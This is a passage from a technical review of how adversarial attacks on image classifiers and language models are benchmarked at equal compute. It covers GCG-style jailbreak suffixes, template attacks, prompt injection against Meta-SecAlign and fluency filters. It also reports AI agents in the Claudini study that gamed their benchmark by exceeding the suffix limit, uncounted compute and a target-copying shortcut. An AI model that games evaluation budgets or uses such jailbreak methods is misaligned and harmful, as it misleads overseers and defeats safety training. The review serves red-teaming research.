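Other attacks change the surrogate. RFA uses an adversarially trained model. LGV fine-tunes the surrogate at a high learning rate and collects several versions along the way. MoreBayesian fine-tunes it to get a distribution of plausible models to sample from.

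### Ten iterations for every attack

The MI-FGSM paper ran its attacks for ten iterations. Later papers copied this number, and usually also μ = 1 and a step size of a tenth of the allowed perturbation. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Yao and Wang, 2024) tested whether these settings suit every attack. It computed attacks on VGG-16 with ε = 16/255 and varied the number of iterations from 1 to 20, the step size from 0.8 to 1.2 times the usual value, and μ from 0 to 2.

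The best number of iterations differed widely between attacks. I-FGSM transferred less well with more iterations. GIMI-FGSM, which uses a trial run to initialize its momentum, peaked at five iterations. VMI-FGSM, which combines momentum with variance tuning, kept improving as iterations were added. The table gives average success rates in percent for five of the seven tuned attacks.

| Attack | Usual settings | Best settings | Change |
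|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.1 | 51.6 | +15.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 55.6 | 56.7 | +1.1 |
| NI-FGSM | 57.4 | 58.6 | +1.2 |
| EMI-FGSM | 65.0 | 67.1 | +2.1 |
| VMI-FGSM | 69.5 | 73.8 | +4.3 |

MI-FGSM's lead over I-FGSM shrinks from 19.5 points with the usual settings to 5.1 with the best ones, so most of the apparent benefit of momentum in this test came from running I-FGSM with poorly suited settings. The order of the seven attacks does not change, however, so momentum still helps, but by less than the usual settings suggested. The best settings can only be identified in hindsight, because finding them requires measuring success on the targets.

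Ten iterations also take more computation for some attacks than for others. In these experiments, VMI-FGSM computed gradients at 20 extra points in each iteration and EMI-FGSM at 11. Ten iterations of VMI-FGSM therefore require about 210 gradient computations, compared with ten for MI-FGSM.

The convention of comparing attacks at ten iterations also favors momentum attacks. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) plotted each attack's success on the target model against the number of iterations. Three momentum attacks converged within ten iterations, and running them longer could make them worse. Attacks in the other iterative families were often still improving at that point, so the study ran them for 50.

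### Augmentation as the hidden cause of gains

VMI-FGSM's extra gradients raise the question of whether variance tuning (VT) works for the reason its inventors gave. VT measures how the gradient at the current image differs from the average gradient at nearby noisy copies, and uses the difference as a correction. If the attack computed the correction at the same image as the gradient, the sum would be

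∇L(xₜ) + [average of ∇L at noisy copies − ∇L(xₜ)] = average of ∇L at noisy copies

The gradient at the current image cancels, leaving an average over noisy copies of the image. The published attack takes its correction from the previous iteration, so the cancellation is only approximate, but consecutive images differ little.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, tested the simpler explanation by comparing VT with a baseline that adds the same kind of noise, computes the same number of gradients per iteration and averages them, but omits VT's correction. They built similar baselines for IR, which randomly drops patches of the perturbation, and TAIG, which scales the image and adds noise. All three baselines transferred better than the corresponding attacks. Li and colleagues conclude that augmentation and averaging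 probably account for most of the three attacks' success.

Unequal averaging also distorted comparisons among the augmentation attacks. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) introduced DI. Combined with momentum, DI reached an average success rate of 73.0% against defenses from a 2017 competition, 6.6 points more than the competition's winning attack. DI used one altered copy per iteration, but later papers compared it with new attacks that averaged several copies.

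Zhao and colleagues show how much this matters with attacks computed on the Inception-v3 classifier and tested on ResNet-50. VT with 20 copies succeeded on 68.62% of images and DI with one copy on 65.38%, so VT appeared better. With 20 copies, DI reached 76.46%. They then compared five augmentation attacks, each using five copies and 50 iterations. The table gives their success rates in percent with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ε = 16/255. ViT is a vision transformer, a newer type of classifier than the other three.

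| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, no augmentation | 79.6 | 72.7 | 43.6 | 21.2 |
| DI (2019) | 99.0 | 99.1 | 69.8 | 36.9 |
| TI (2019) | 96.9 | 96.1 | 63.0 | 34.5 |
| SI (2020) | 93.8 | 85.6 | 61.8 | 29.5 |
| VT (2021) | 95.4 | 92.5 | 67.1 | 35.9 |
| Admix (2021) | 86.7 | 83.5 | 53.4 | 26.5 |

DI, which shares the earliest date, leads on all four targets, though only by a point on ViT. VT beats TI on Inception-v3 and ViT, although Zhao and colleagues say that DI and TI consistently do best. They credit DI's success to the variety of inputs it creates, which they measure by how much each augmentation changes the model's output. DI scores highest on this measure and Admix lowest. VT scores below SI but transfers better to all four targets, so variety can't be the whole explanation.

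Zhao and colleagues stripped each attack down to its core technique, so they tested Admix without the SI-style image scaling that the published attack includes. The Admix result in the table therefore shows that blending in another image is a weak augmentation by itself, but it doesn't show that the complete attack is weak.

Not every study finds that extra copies help DI. Zhang and colleagues varied the number from 1 to 20 and saw little effect on DI but a large one on SI, Admix and SSA, a 2022 attack that alters an image's frequencies. SSA performed best. They also found that DI transferred better when it padded images to three times their size instead of the usual 1.1. The attack DEM combines both changes by averaging over several DI-like copies with different resizing factors. In the 2026 tests by Wang and colleagues, DEM averaged 68.1% and DI 49.6%. These results show that a stronger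 version of DI is possible, but they don't separate the effect of more copies from that of more resizing. Zhao and colleagues tested no augmentation attack newer than 2021, so their results don't show whether DI would beat SSA at equal running time.

### Gains that survive a stronger baseline

Augmentation causes some false gains because it works so well. Li and colleagues searched for the best combination of augmentations and momentum, using ten models as surrogates and targets in turn. They ran every attack for 100 iterations at ε = 8/255 and passed the altered images through each target's normal resizing and cropping, a step that earlier papers often skipped. They report the targets' robust accuracy, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks.

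I-FGSM left the targets with an average accuracy of 91.6%. The best combination added noise, dropped patches of the perturbation, applied DI and TI, and used a variant of momentum. It lowered accuracy to 42.4%. Each iteration used only one altered copy, so the two attacks computed the same number of gradients. The 49-point difference probably overstates the gain, since 100 iterations are too many for I-FGSM, but it is so large that combining augmentations almost certainly helps. The type of momentum hardly mattered, since the three best combinations used different types and scored within 0.04 points of each other. Adding SI or Admix to the best combination made it slightly worse.

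Li and colleagues then tested whether altering gradients and changing surrogates still helped when added to this combination. The table shows the target models' average accuracy (%) with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Added method | On plain I-FGSM | On the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8 | 35.7 |
| NAA (2022) | 70.3 | 38.0 |
| SGM (2020) | 72.6 | 32.0 |
| RFA (2021) | 47.5 | 43.0 |
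| DRA (2022) | 48.6 | 51.1 |
| LGV (2022) | 74.8 | 31.8 |
| MoreBayesian (2023) | 63.4 | 27.1 |

With plain I-FGSM, RFA and DRA (which also fine-tunes the surrogate) look much better than LGV and MoreBayesian. With the augmentations, RFA and DRA do worse than an attack on the unmodified surrogate, while LGV and MoreBayesian do better. The augmentations also make NAA redundant. Averaged over all ten surrogates, adding NAA to plain I-FGSM lowered accuracy by a further 19 points, but adding it to the combination raised accuracy by 0.2 points.

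SGM's gain is smaller on ResNet-50 but doesn't disappear, and with EfficientNetV2 as the surrogate, SGM lowers the targets' accuracy from 53.0% to 27.8%. SE and PNA, two methods designed for vision transformers, also keep large gains on some surrogates. With DeiT, SE lowers accuracy from 36.6% to 18.6%, but with ViT it raises accuracy from 32.7% to 35.9%. A paper that tested only one of these two surrogates could therefore report either a large gain or none.

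MoreBayesian's gain of 8.6 points is the largest in the table, but it calls for some caution because the same four researchers wrote both MoreBayesian and the benchmark. They did tune the competing methods, using 500 images that were not in the test, and they checked their conclusions on 15 more target models. Wang and colleagues, a different team, also found MoreBayesian the best of eight attacks that use several surrogate models. Its average success rate was 74.1%, compared with 66.8% for simple averaging. Neither test equalized computation, and MoreBayesian has to fine-tune the surrogate before averaging its loss over several sampled models.

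Generative attacks, which train a network to turn any image into an adversarial example in one pass, also look weaker against the stronger baseline. Zhao and colleagues, who tested techniques separately, found generative attacks the strongest overall. Li and colleagues found that the best one, GAPF, reduced the targets' average accuracy to 52.9%, while the combined augmentations reduced it to 31.1% using the same surrogate. An attacker with a very large number of images might still prefer GAPF because its network needs to be trained only once.

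### From iterations to seconds

Giving attacks the same augmentations makes their iterations more alike, but an iteration still takes longer in some attacks than in others. Suya and colleagues argue that researchers should compare attacks at equal running time, since attackers care about time rather than the number of iterations.

In this invented example, attack A takes one second per iteration and attack B takes two. The table gives their success rates on the target in percent.

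| Iterations | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 28 |
| 20 | 35 | 42 |
| 40 | 50 | 56 |
| 80 | 54 | 60 |

B is ahead in every row, but A leads at equal running time for the first two cut-offs. After 20 seconds, A has reached 35% and B 28%. After 40 seconds, A has run for 40 iterations and reached 50%, while B has run for 20 and reached 42%. After 80 seconds, B leads by 56% to 54% because A has almost stopped improving. The ranking at equal time depends on the time allowed, so a single cut-off isn't enough to compare them.

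Suya and colleagues found that two attacks changed order when compared at equal running time instead of equal iterations. From 20 selected attacks, they plotted 11 with a wide range of running times, first for 100 iterations and then for 30 minutes per batch of images. An attack succeeded if it made the DenseNet-201 classifier predict a chosen wrong class. At equal iterations, MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with DI, was slightly behind SMI-FGSM, which uses a spatial form of momentum. But MIDI-FGSM ran nearly twice as fast and was ahead at equal time. Its lead over a version of Admix also grew considerably.

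The number of iterations alone made a large difference. Published targeted attacks had typically stopped at about 40 iterations. MIDI-FGSM's success rate was below 20% at that point and rose to nearly 80% with a longer run, which still took less time than 40 iterations of the Admix version. SMIMI-FGSM, the strongest attack in most of these tests, improved less, from about 75% to 85%.

Equal running time is an imperfect basis for comparison because it rewards efficient code as well as efficient algorithms, as the AttackBench timings showed. Suya and colleagues acknowledge that counting operations also has merits, but they chose time because the parts of an attack are hard to put on a common scale across different hardware. Their curves also show the success rate at every moment, which a real attacker would not see. MIDI-FGSM's rate fluctuated between 70% and 80% late in the run, and an attacker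 would have had to stop without knowing the current rate.

They also recommend harder tests. With ordinary target models and ε = 16/255, nearly all the attacks succeed almost every time if any wrong class counts as success, which hides the differences between them. When ε was halved, some success rates fell below 60%. Against a target model with adversarial training, the best and worst attacks were about 30 percentage points apart. SMIMI-FGSM lost its lead to VMI-FGSM and a related attack on one especially robust target model.

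### The 2026 benchmark and commercial services

These calls for equal budgets have had limited effect. Wang and colleagues published the largest comparison so far in February 2026, covering more than 100 transfer attacks. They ran untargeted attacks for ten iterations and targeted ones for 300, regardless of how much compute each iteration took. They recommend that future papers report the compute used, but their own results list only success rates.

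Their main complaint is that many newer attacks fail to beat older ones. Of the 21 gradient-based attacks that they list after VMI-FGSM, ten have a lower average success rate than its 52.7%. This partly repeats the problem they criticize, because VMI-FGSM uses many gradients per iteration and some of the ten use only one. AI-FGTM is an example. MI-FGSM, which also uses one gradient per iteration, is a fairer rival, and AI-FGTM still loses to it by 36.3% to 38.3%. (Xiaosen Wang, the benchmark's first author, also co-wrote VMI-FGSM.)

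The newest attacks have much larger leads. MEF, which looks for regions where the loss stays high in every direction, averages 77.5%, and OPS, an augmentation attack, averages 91.2%. Both compute gradients at several points around the image or on several altered copies. Leads of 25 points or more over VMI-FGSM may well reflect better algorithms, but without knowing how much computation each attack uses, we can't tell how much of those leads would remain if VMI-FGSM or DI used the same number of gradients.

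Wang and colleagues also do not say whether each target classified the original images correctly, so their success rates may include images the models already misclassified. Most attacks, even those that barely transfer to other targets, score between 39% and 45% against the adversarially trained target.

There is less evidence for commercial systems. Wang and colleagues review attacks on multimodal models, which take both images and text, but they test only image classifiers. Attacks on multimodal models often exploit how a model links images with text, so rankings from classifiers may not apply to them.

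Google's image-recognition service has had more direct tests, with 100 images per attack. Zhao and colleagues recorded success rates of 67% for Admix, 66% for SI, 65% for DI, 62% for TI and 61% for VT. DI is no longer first, but with so few images each rate has a standard error of about five points, so the differences among these five could be due to chance. GAPF's lead, at 94%, is clearer. Zhang and colleagues tried five attacks on the same service, using VGG-16 as the surrogate. Better settings alone raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 35.2%, and their new techniques added another 10.8 points.

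## Language-model attacks compared at equal FLOPs

Researchers who compare transfer attacks mostly still count iterations, but some who study attacks on language models have begun to count FLOPs. *Claudini*, whose first version appeared in March 2026, contains the largest comparison of language-model attacks at equal FLOPs. To give its AI agents a starting point, the team collected 33 attacks published between 2019 and 2026 and ran each with the same FLOP budget and suffix length.

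### What 10¹⁷ FLOPs buys

As before, a forward pass over L tokens counts as 2NL FLOPs and a backward pass as 4NL, where N is the number of model parameters outside the embedding layers and L includes both input and output tokens.

The main test in *Claudini* uses a 15-token suffix and a 10-token target, so L is 25. The calculations below assume a model with 7 billion parameters.

- A forward pass takes 2 × (7 × 10⁹) × 25 = 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOPs.
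- A backward pass takes twice that, 7 × 10¹¹.
- A GCG step with 512 candidates takes 513 forward passes and one backward pass, or 1.8 × 10¹⁴.
- The budget of 10¹⁷ FLOPs therefore buys about 550 steps.

The original GCG experiments ran for 500 steps, so the budget is close to ordinary use. Attacks that use less compute per step get many more steps. ADC, for example, optimizes 16 continuous relaxations of a suffix at once. If each takes one forward and one backward pass per step, ADC gets about 6,000 steps. A random search that tests one new suffix per step gets about 286,000.

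The estimate for the backward pass probably overstates ADC's computation a little. It comes from model training, where the backward pass also computes gradients for the weights. An attack needs only the gradient with respect to its input, which takes about half as much computation. For GCG the difference is negligible, because nearly all its computation goes into testing candidates.

*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average of 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs for a GCG step on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. With 512 candidates, the formula gives the same figure if the suffix and target total about 40 tokens, which is plausible. A step of REINFORCE-GCG, a 2025 variant that uses a judge model's evaluations of sampled answers, takes 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, over four times as much. Sampling a 256-token answer takes 3.8 × 10¹² FLOPs, so an attacker could sample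 more than 80 answers with the compute of one GCG step.

### The published attacks at their default settings

Each target in *Claudini* is a sequence of ten random tokens, and the suffix is the model's entire input, with no harmful request and no refusal to overcome. A random sequence has no meaning for an attack to exploit, so a lower loss should reflect a better search. A solution should exist, since a 15-token input has room for an instruction to repeat the ten tokens, but none of the published methods found one.

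The token-forcing losses are evidently averages over the ten target tokens. A model that assigned equal probability to each of 32,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.4. GCG averages 4.43 over five models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B), which corresponds to a probability of about 1.2% for a typical target token. This is far above chance, but still far too low for the models to produce the whole sequence.

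GCG's own advance over older methods holds up well. In the original paper, GBDA and PEZ used less than a tenth as much computation as GCG. At equal FLOPs, GBDA averages 11.01 and PEZ 11.21, and both are no better than chance on most of the models. AutoPrompt, the older method closest to GCG in design, averages 9.24.

Only six of the 24 attacks in the results from 2024 or later beat GCG. (These six fill seven rows of the table because one appears in two versions.) Two attacks that search over continuous stand-ins for tokens, ADC and a text version of PGD, finish within 0.04 of GCG, and the rest do worse.

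Each of the six changes a different part of GCG:

- I-GCG changes the backward pass so that more of the gradient comes from the model's skip connections, much as SGM does in image transfer attacks. This component is called LSGM. A second component, LILA, adds a loss on the model's internal activations.
- MAC averages the gradient over past steps, like the momentum attacks on images.
- MC-GCG combines several token swaps in one step.
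- AttnGCG adds a loss that rewards the model for attending to the suffix.
- Probe Sampling uses a small, cheap model to screen candidates before the target model sees them.
- TAO changes how the attack shortlists replacement tokens.

In 2024, two research teams each named their attack I-GCG. *Claudini* keeps that name for the attack by Li, Guo and colleagues, who also built one of the transfer benchmarks, and calls the one by Jia, Pang and colleagues MC-GCG.

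*TAO-Attack* (2026) addresses a flaw in how GCG shortlists replacement tokens. GCG scores each token by multiplying its distance from the current token by how well its direction matches the one in which the loss falls fastest. A token at distance 1 with a match of 0.9 scores 0.9, while one at distance 4 with a match of 0.3 scores 1.2, so GCG prefers the second even though its direction is a poor match. TAO first discards tokens whose direction matches poorly, and only then considers distance. This change lowers the average loss from 4.43 to 3.26, the second-largest drop of the six, after the LSGM-only version of I-GCG, which reaches 3.23.

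### The same tuning for every attack

Each attack used its default settings in these results, and GCG's defaults date from 2023. The researchers therefore tuned 25 of the methods automatically, giving each 100 trials with Optuna, a program that uses earlier trials to decide which settings to try next. They left out Probe Sampling because tuning it would also mean choosing a small model. They then ran the 12 methods that performed best after tuning on new targets.

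The table shows how far each method's loss is below GCG's. A negative number means GCG has the lower loss. The last two columns give the tuned result for Qwen-2.5-7B, the only model used for tuning, and the average for the other four models.

| Method | Default settings | After tuning | After tuning, Qwen | After tuning, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG | 1.00 | 0.75 | 3.08 | 0.18 |
| MAC | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
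| I-GCG, LSGM only | 1.20 | 0.29 | 2.85 | −0.35 |
| MC-GCG | 0.55 | 0.06 | −0.02 | 0.09 |
| TAO | 1.17 | −0.20 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| AttnGCG | 0.67 | −0.42 | −0.59 | −0.37 |

Tuning lowered GCG's loss by 1.17, from 4.43 to 3.26, as large a change as TAO's lead at default settings. MC-GCG's lead over tuned GCG nearly disappeared, and TAO and AttnGCG fell behind it. A paper introducing any of these three attacks could have reported a clear gain over default GCG at equal FLOPs, but most of that gain would have come from GCG's poor settings.

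After tuning, I-GCG keeps three quarters of its lead over GCG, but four fifths of what remains comes from Qwen. On Qwen, tuned I-GCG reaches 2.24 and tuned GCG 5.32, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 1.5. On the other four models, the average lead is only 0.18, and GCG is ahead on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B. Tuning on Qwen is probably not the main reason for this pattern, because I-GCG's lead at default settings was already 3.58 on Qwen and 0.36 elsewhere. Something about Qwen seems to make LSGM especially useful. A paper that tested only on Qwen would therefore have found a much larger advance than the average across the five models.

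MAC is the steadier improvement, leading on the other four models by 0.36 before tuning and 0.42 after. But it loses to tuned GCG by 0.61 on Llama-2-7B. Individual runs also vary a lot. On Gemma-7B, for example, MAC scores 2.44 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and GCG scores 3.55 with a standard deviation of 1.9. With this much variation, a lead of a few tenths is weak evidence that an attack is better, and MC-GCG's lead of 0.06 provides none.

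Methods did not benefit equally from the same tuning effort. TAO got worse after tuning, even on Qwen, where its loss rose from 5.16 to 5.55, evidently because the new settings overfitted the few targets used for tuning. Tuning lowered ADC's loss on Qwen from 8.62 to 5.24 but raised it on Llama-2-7B from 6.63 to 10.89, so its average rose from 4.47 to 6.03. A sensible user would go back to the defaults for both methods. TAO's average with default settings is 3.26, the same as tuned GCG's, so it is fairer to call the two level than to say that TAO lost. A better experiment would tune on several models and include the defaults among the candidate settings.

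### Variants that promise speed

Some variants of GCG are designed to reach the same success rate in less time. Mask-GCG learns which suffix tokens matter least and removes them. Mu, Ying and colleagues (2025) report in *Mask-GCG* that this cut the average attack time by 16.8% without significantly changing the success rate, in tests on three models with 50 harmful requests.

The FLOPs formula suggests that removing tokens accounts for only a small part of this saving. With 20-token suffixes, the method removed 4.1% of the tokens on average, or less than one token. Because FLOPs are proportional to the number of tokens, this can't save more than about 4% per step, but the average time fell by 16.5%. Runs that succeeded sooner could account for the rest. On Llama-2-7B, where the time fell by 29%, success rose from 58% to 68%, or five more requests out of 50. Mu and colleagues treat differences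 in success of this size as noise, and part of the time saved may also be noise.

*Claudini* ranks Mask-GCG below GCG, with a loss of 5.62 at default settings and 5.18 after tuning. This doesn't refute Mask-GCG's claim about speed, because the benchmark fixes the suffix length and the researchers had to switch off token removal. The default result also depends heavily on one model, Gemma-7B, where Mask-GCG fails almost completely, with a loss of 12.34 to GCG's 5.04. On the other four models, Mask-GCG averages 3.9 and GCG averages 4.3. SM-GCG, another 2025 variant, shows the same pattern. GCG beats both variants on these four models only after tuning.

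*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) speeds up GCG by replacing the backward pass with a linear prediction of the gradient, fitted to the model's internal activations. The attack uses this prediction only to propose tokens and still picks the best candidate by its true loss. On HarmBench's harmful requests, success was 50.9% with predicted gradients and 49.4% with exact ones on Qwen2.5-3B, and 19.4% and 17.2% on Llama-2-7B. The confidence intervals overlap, so the new version is about as strong as GCG, and it handled roughly 1.5 to 3 times as many prompts per second.

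This gain in running time would barely change a FLOP count. In a GCG step with 512 candidates, the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, the equivalent of 3 forward passes out of 515. Removing both would save 0.6% of the FLOPs. Even with ten candidates, the step would be only 1.3 times as fast. Unless the test used very few candidates, most of the speed-up must come from the software or hardware, for instance from backward passes that use the graphics card inefficiently. The prediction is also specific to one model and one kind of prompt, so an attacker has to refit it when either changes.

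### Attacks written by AI agents

The agents in *Claudini* went beyond tuning and wrote new versions of attacks. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 started with the published attacks and their results. In each of 100 experiments, it wrote a new version, ran it on five random targets and used the result to plan the next one. It worked first on Qwen-2.5-7B, then on Llama-2-7B and finally on Gemma-7B. Its two best versions tied at an average loss of 1.85 on new targets, compared with 2.51 for tuned I-GCG.

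The agent mostly recombined published ideas. Its best attacks combine ADC's continuous search with I-GCG's change to the backward pass, and most versions differ from an earlier one only in their settings. In a separate run, an agent using another company's model, Kimi K2.6, arrived at the same combination with different settings. The researchers say they saw no fundamentally new algorithm. They advise authors to tune older attacks as thoroughly as their own.

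The comparison with the tuned attacks is not quite even, since the agent developed its methods on three of the five test models and Optuna used only one. On the two remaining models, which give a fairer test, the agent's version 53 has an average loss of 0.54, compared with 1.62 for tuned MAC and 1.94 for tuned I-GCG. ADC averages 1.42 with its default settings and has the lowest loss of any method on Gemma-2-2B, at 0.27. Most of the agent's gain seems real, though ADC's low losses suggest that the choice of starting point matters a lot. On Llama-2-7B, the agent's two best versions have losses of 4.17 and 4.49, well above tuned GCG's 3.05, even though the agent ran dozens of experiments on that model.

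The advantage also holds for a more realistic attack. The team tried the methods on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the documents it reads. On 50 new tasks with 10¹⁸ FLOPs each, the best agent-written attacks always made the model output a chosen word, while the best tuned version of a published attack did so on 82% of the tasks. The first version of the paper reported 56% for the best baseline, so the agents' reported lead has shrunk from 44 points to 18.

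Agents also produced some false gains. The agent that lengthened its suffix past the limit evaded the compute budget too. It was attacking GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that screens messages for harmful content, and its best legitimate version had reached a training loss of 1.188. The agent then searched for a lucky random starting point, which reduced the loss to 0.602. Next, it started each run from the suffix that the previous run had found, and the loss fell to 0.028. If an attack starts from a suffix that took 20 earlier runs to find, it uses 21 compute budgets in total, but only one is counted.

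Those tricks brought no benefit on new targets, but one found by an agent running GPT-5.5 did. The target was shorter than the suffix, so the agent could include it in the starting suffix. This version reached a loss of 0.04 on new targets, lower than any other method tested on Qwen, because the trick works equally well for any random target. On Meta-SecAlign, it did worse than the best tuned baseline. The researchers told the agent not to pursue the shortcut, since it didn't improve the search, and left this version out of the main comparison.

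### Random search with a good template

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, by Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, reaches a very different ranking. The researchers tested five attacks on ten models with 300 harmful requests and used a judge model to classify each answer as a success or failure. They plotted success against the total FLOPs used by all parts of each attack. Each attack kept its own stopping rule, and there was no common budget.

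They also required the attacks to be fluent. They counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of ordinary text, and used the counts to filter out any prompt with an eight-token stretch that was too improbable. They set the threshold so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass. The table gives average success rates in percent without the filter, with the filter, and with the filter after the researchers adapted each attack to it.

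| Attack | No filter | Filter, attack unchanged | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89 | 0 | 82 |
| GCG | 28 | 1 | 24 |
| AutoDAN | 22 | 16 | 19 |
| PAIR | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| BEAST | 10 | 9 | 10 |

(GCG's 1% is the average of the results for the ten models. The paper's summary row has 9%, apparently by mistake.)

AutoDAN, PAIR and BEAST all try to write readable prompts, and papers on such attacks often stress that GCG's gibberish is easy to filter out. The middle column supports this, since all three do better than PRS and GCG when those two are not adapted to the filter. Once adapted, PRS and GCG return to the first two places.

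Surprisingly, PRS succeeds more than three times as often as GCG without using gradients. It makes random changes to a suffix and keeps those that raise the probability of the first target token. It also uses less compute. On Llama-2-7B, the median PRS run without the filter took 3.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. By the formula above, a full 500-step GCG run on a model of that size takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁷, even if each pass covers only 100 tokens.

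*Claudini* reports the opposite order, with GCG eighth out of 33 rows at an average loss of 4.43 and PRS 27th at 12.33. The two studies share some researchers, and Maksym Andriushchenko, one of PRS's inventors, co-wrote *Claudini*, so unfamiliarity with PRS is unlikely to explain the difference.

*Claudini* tested PRS without most of its parts. The original attack wraps the request in a long, hand-written template that tells the model how to answer and discourages refusals. It starts from a suffix that already works fairly well against the target model, needs to raise the probability of only one token, and uses a judge model to decide when to stop. *Claudini* removed the template, the prepared suffix and the judge, and required the attack to force all ten target tokens. This left only random search, which is much less efficient than GCG at equal FLOPs.

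PRS probably owes most of its success to its template, its starting suffix and its easier objective. Its FLOPs count is also too low because it leaves out the search for the starting suffix. Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge this problem for both PRS and AutoDAN. They add that developers will probably train newer models to resist such prompts, which would make the advantage short-lived.

The two studies differ in all of these parts at once, and in the task, so they can't show how much each part contributes. The most informative experiment, which neither study ran, would give GCG the same template and starting suffix as PRS. If GCG then matched or beat PRS, the random search would explain none of PRS's lead.

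MC-GCG shows a similar but smaller discrepancy. Mu and colleagues, who call it I-GCG, measured an average success rate of 100% for this attack and 77% for GCG. In *Claudini*, its lead after tuning is only 0.06. But the published attack also varies the wording of the target answer, which it can't do in a test with random targets. Its advantage in practice may well come more from the wording than from the search.

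Templates also do well at very small budgets. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested an attack that picks at random from eight ready-made templates for disguising a request. On Qwen2.5-7B, it reached 50% success after an average of 2.3 × 10¹³ FLOPs, compared with 4.0 × 10¹⁴ for GCG. However, GCG ran for at most ten steps with 128 candidates each, so it tested at most 1,280 candidates instead of the 256,000 in its original configuration. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about which attack would do better at 10¹⁷ FLOPs, 250 times the average at which GCG reached 50%.

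Even among the attacks that use less compute, the ranking depends on the measure. PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request after each refusal, succeeded on 97% of requests within ten queries on the same model, and the templates succeeded on 94%. But PAIR needed 1.7 times as many FLOPs as the templates to reach a 50% success rate.

The choice of budget can also make a defense look stronger than it is. Boreiko and colleagues compared their filter with one that uses Llama-2-7B itself to measure fluency. Adapted PRS reached 62% success against each filter, but its median run took 5.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs against their filter and 2.3 × 10¹⁷ against the Llama-2 filter. A benchmark that stopped every attack at 10¹⁷ FLOPs would have cut off at least half the runs against the Llama-2 filter and overstated its robustness to longer runs.

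The stripped-down test is more relevant to claims about a better search algorithm than to whether a model is safe, which depends on the whole attack, including the template. Even for comparing algorithms, it can be unfair to methods that depend on the missing parts, and *Claudini* warns that a low rank does not prove a method is weak. SlotGCG, for example, normally spreads its tokens through the request. The test has no request, so the researchers filled half of the suffix with fixed random tokens, leaving SlotGCG only about half as many tokens to optimise as its rivals. REINFORCE-GCG normally learns from a judge's verdicts on sampled answers. The researchers replaced these verdicts with the share of target tokens that the model reproduced, which for a random target will almost always be zero at the start. The method's average loss of 16 is worse than random guessing would give, and probably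 reflects the missing judge more than the method itself.

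## Experiments on step size, loss function and tuning

Benchmarks compare whole attacks, so they rarely show which part of a new attack makes it stronger. Experiments that change one part at a time are more informative. For image attacks, researchers have mostly studied the step size, the loss function and the starting point, and they have found that adjusting these can often make an older attack as strong as a newer one.

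### When a fixed step goes wrong

Suppose an attack may change one pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels in either direction. The loss peaks at a change of +5.3, and the model makes a mistake only if the change is between +4.8 and +5.8. PGD starts at 0 and always moves one full step towards the peak.

| Step size | Change after each step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4, 8, 4, 8, … | Jumps over the peak forever |
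| 0.25 | 0.25, 0.5, … 2.5 | Still too low after ten steps |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Succeeds on the fifth step |
| 4, then halved twice | 4, 8, 6, 5 | Succeeds on the fourth step |

With more computation, the attack with steps of 0.25 would succeed on its twentieth step. More computation would help the attack with steps of 4 only if that attack also restarted from random points, each of which would have a one-in-four chance of leading to success.

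The attack keeps jumping over the peak because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. An ordinary gradient method would slow down near a smooth peak, where the slope flattens. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) notes that sign-based steps can fail to converge even on convex problems, which have no misleading local optima.

Steps that are too small still weaken attacks in published work. A reviewer of *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), which tests cybersecurity classifiers on tabular data, questioned a result in which ten-step PGD did worse than the single-step fast gradient sign method. The researchers then tried five step sizes from 0.005 to 0.10. PGD grew stronger with each increase and beat the single-step method at 0.05 and above. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a value by at most 0.1, while the single-step method moves it by the full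 ε, which was 0.3 in one of their examples. This explanation applies to any data and is simpler than the researchers' own, which is that the problem is specific to normalized tabular data.

Many researchers use a fixed step of ε/4. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) does too, and describes the choice as consistent with common practice. It runs PGD for 20 steps, enough to cross the whole allowed region more than twice. An attack with these settings can reach any point in that region, but it may not settle on a good one.

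### How APGD chooses its step

APGD, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, starts with large steps and shortens them when progress stalls. The user chooses only the number of iterations. For the ℓ∞ norm, each iteration after the first makes two calculations:

u = Π[ xₖ + η · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ)) ]

xₖ₊₁ = Π[ xₖ + 0.75 · (u − xₖ) + 0.25 · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) ]

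The update first takes an ordinary PGD step of size η, then applies momentum by combining three quarters of that step with a quarter of the previous move. The step size η starts at 2ε, the full width of the allowed region, so the attack can cross from one side to the other in a single step.

At certain checkpoints, APGD decides whether to halve η. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The gaps shrink because the attack explores widely at first and then refines what it has found. It halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

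1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The attack did not halve the step at the last checkpoint, and the best loss so far has not improved since then.

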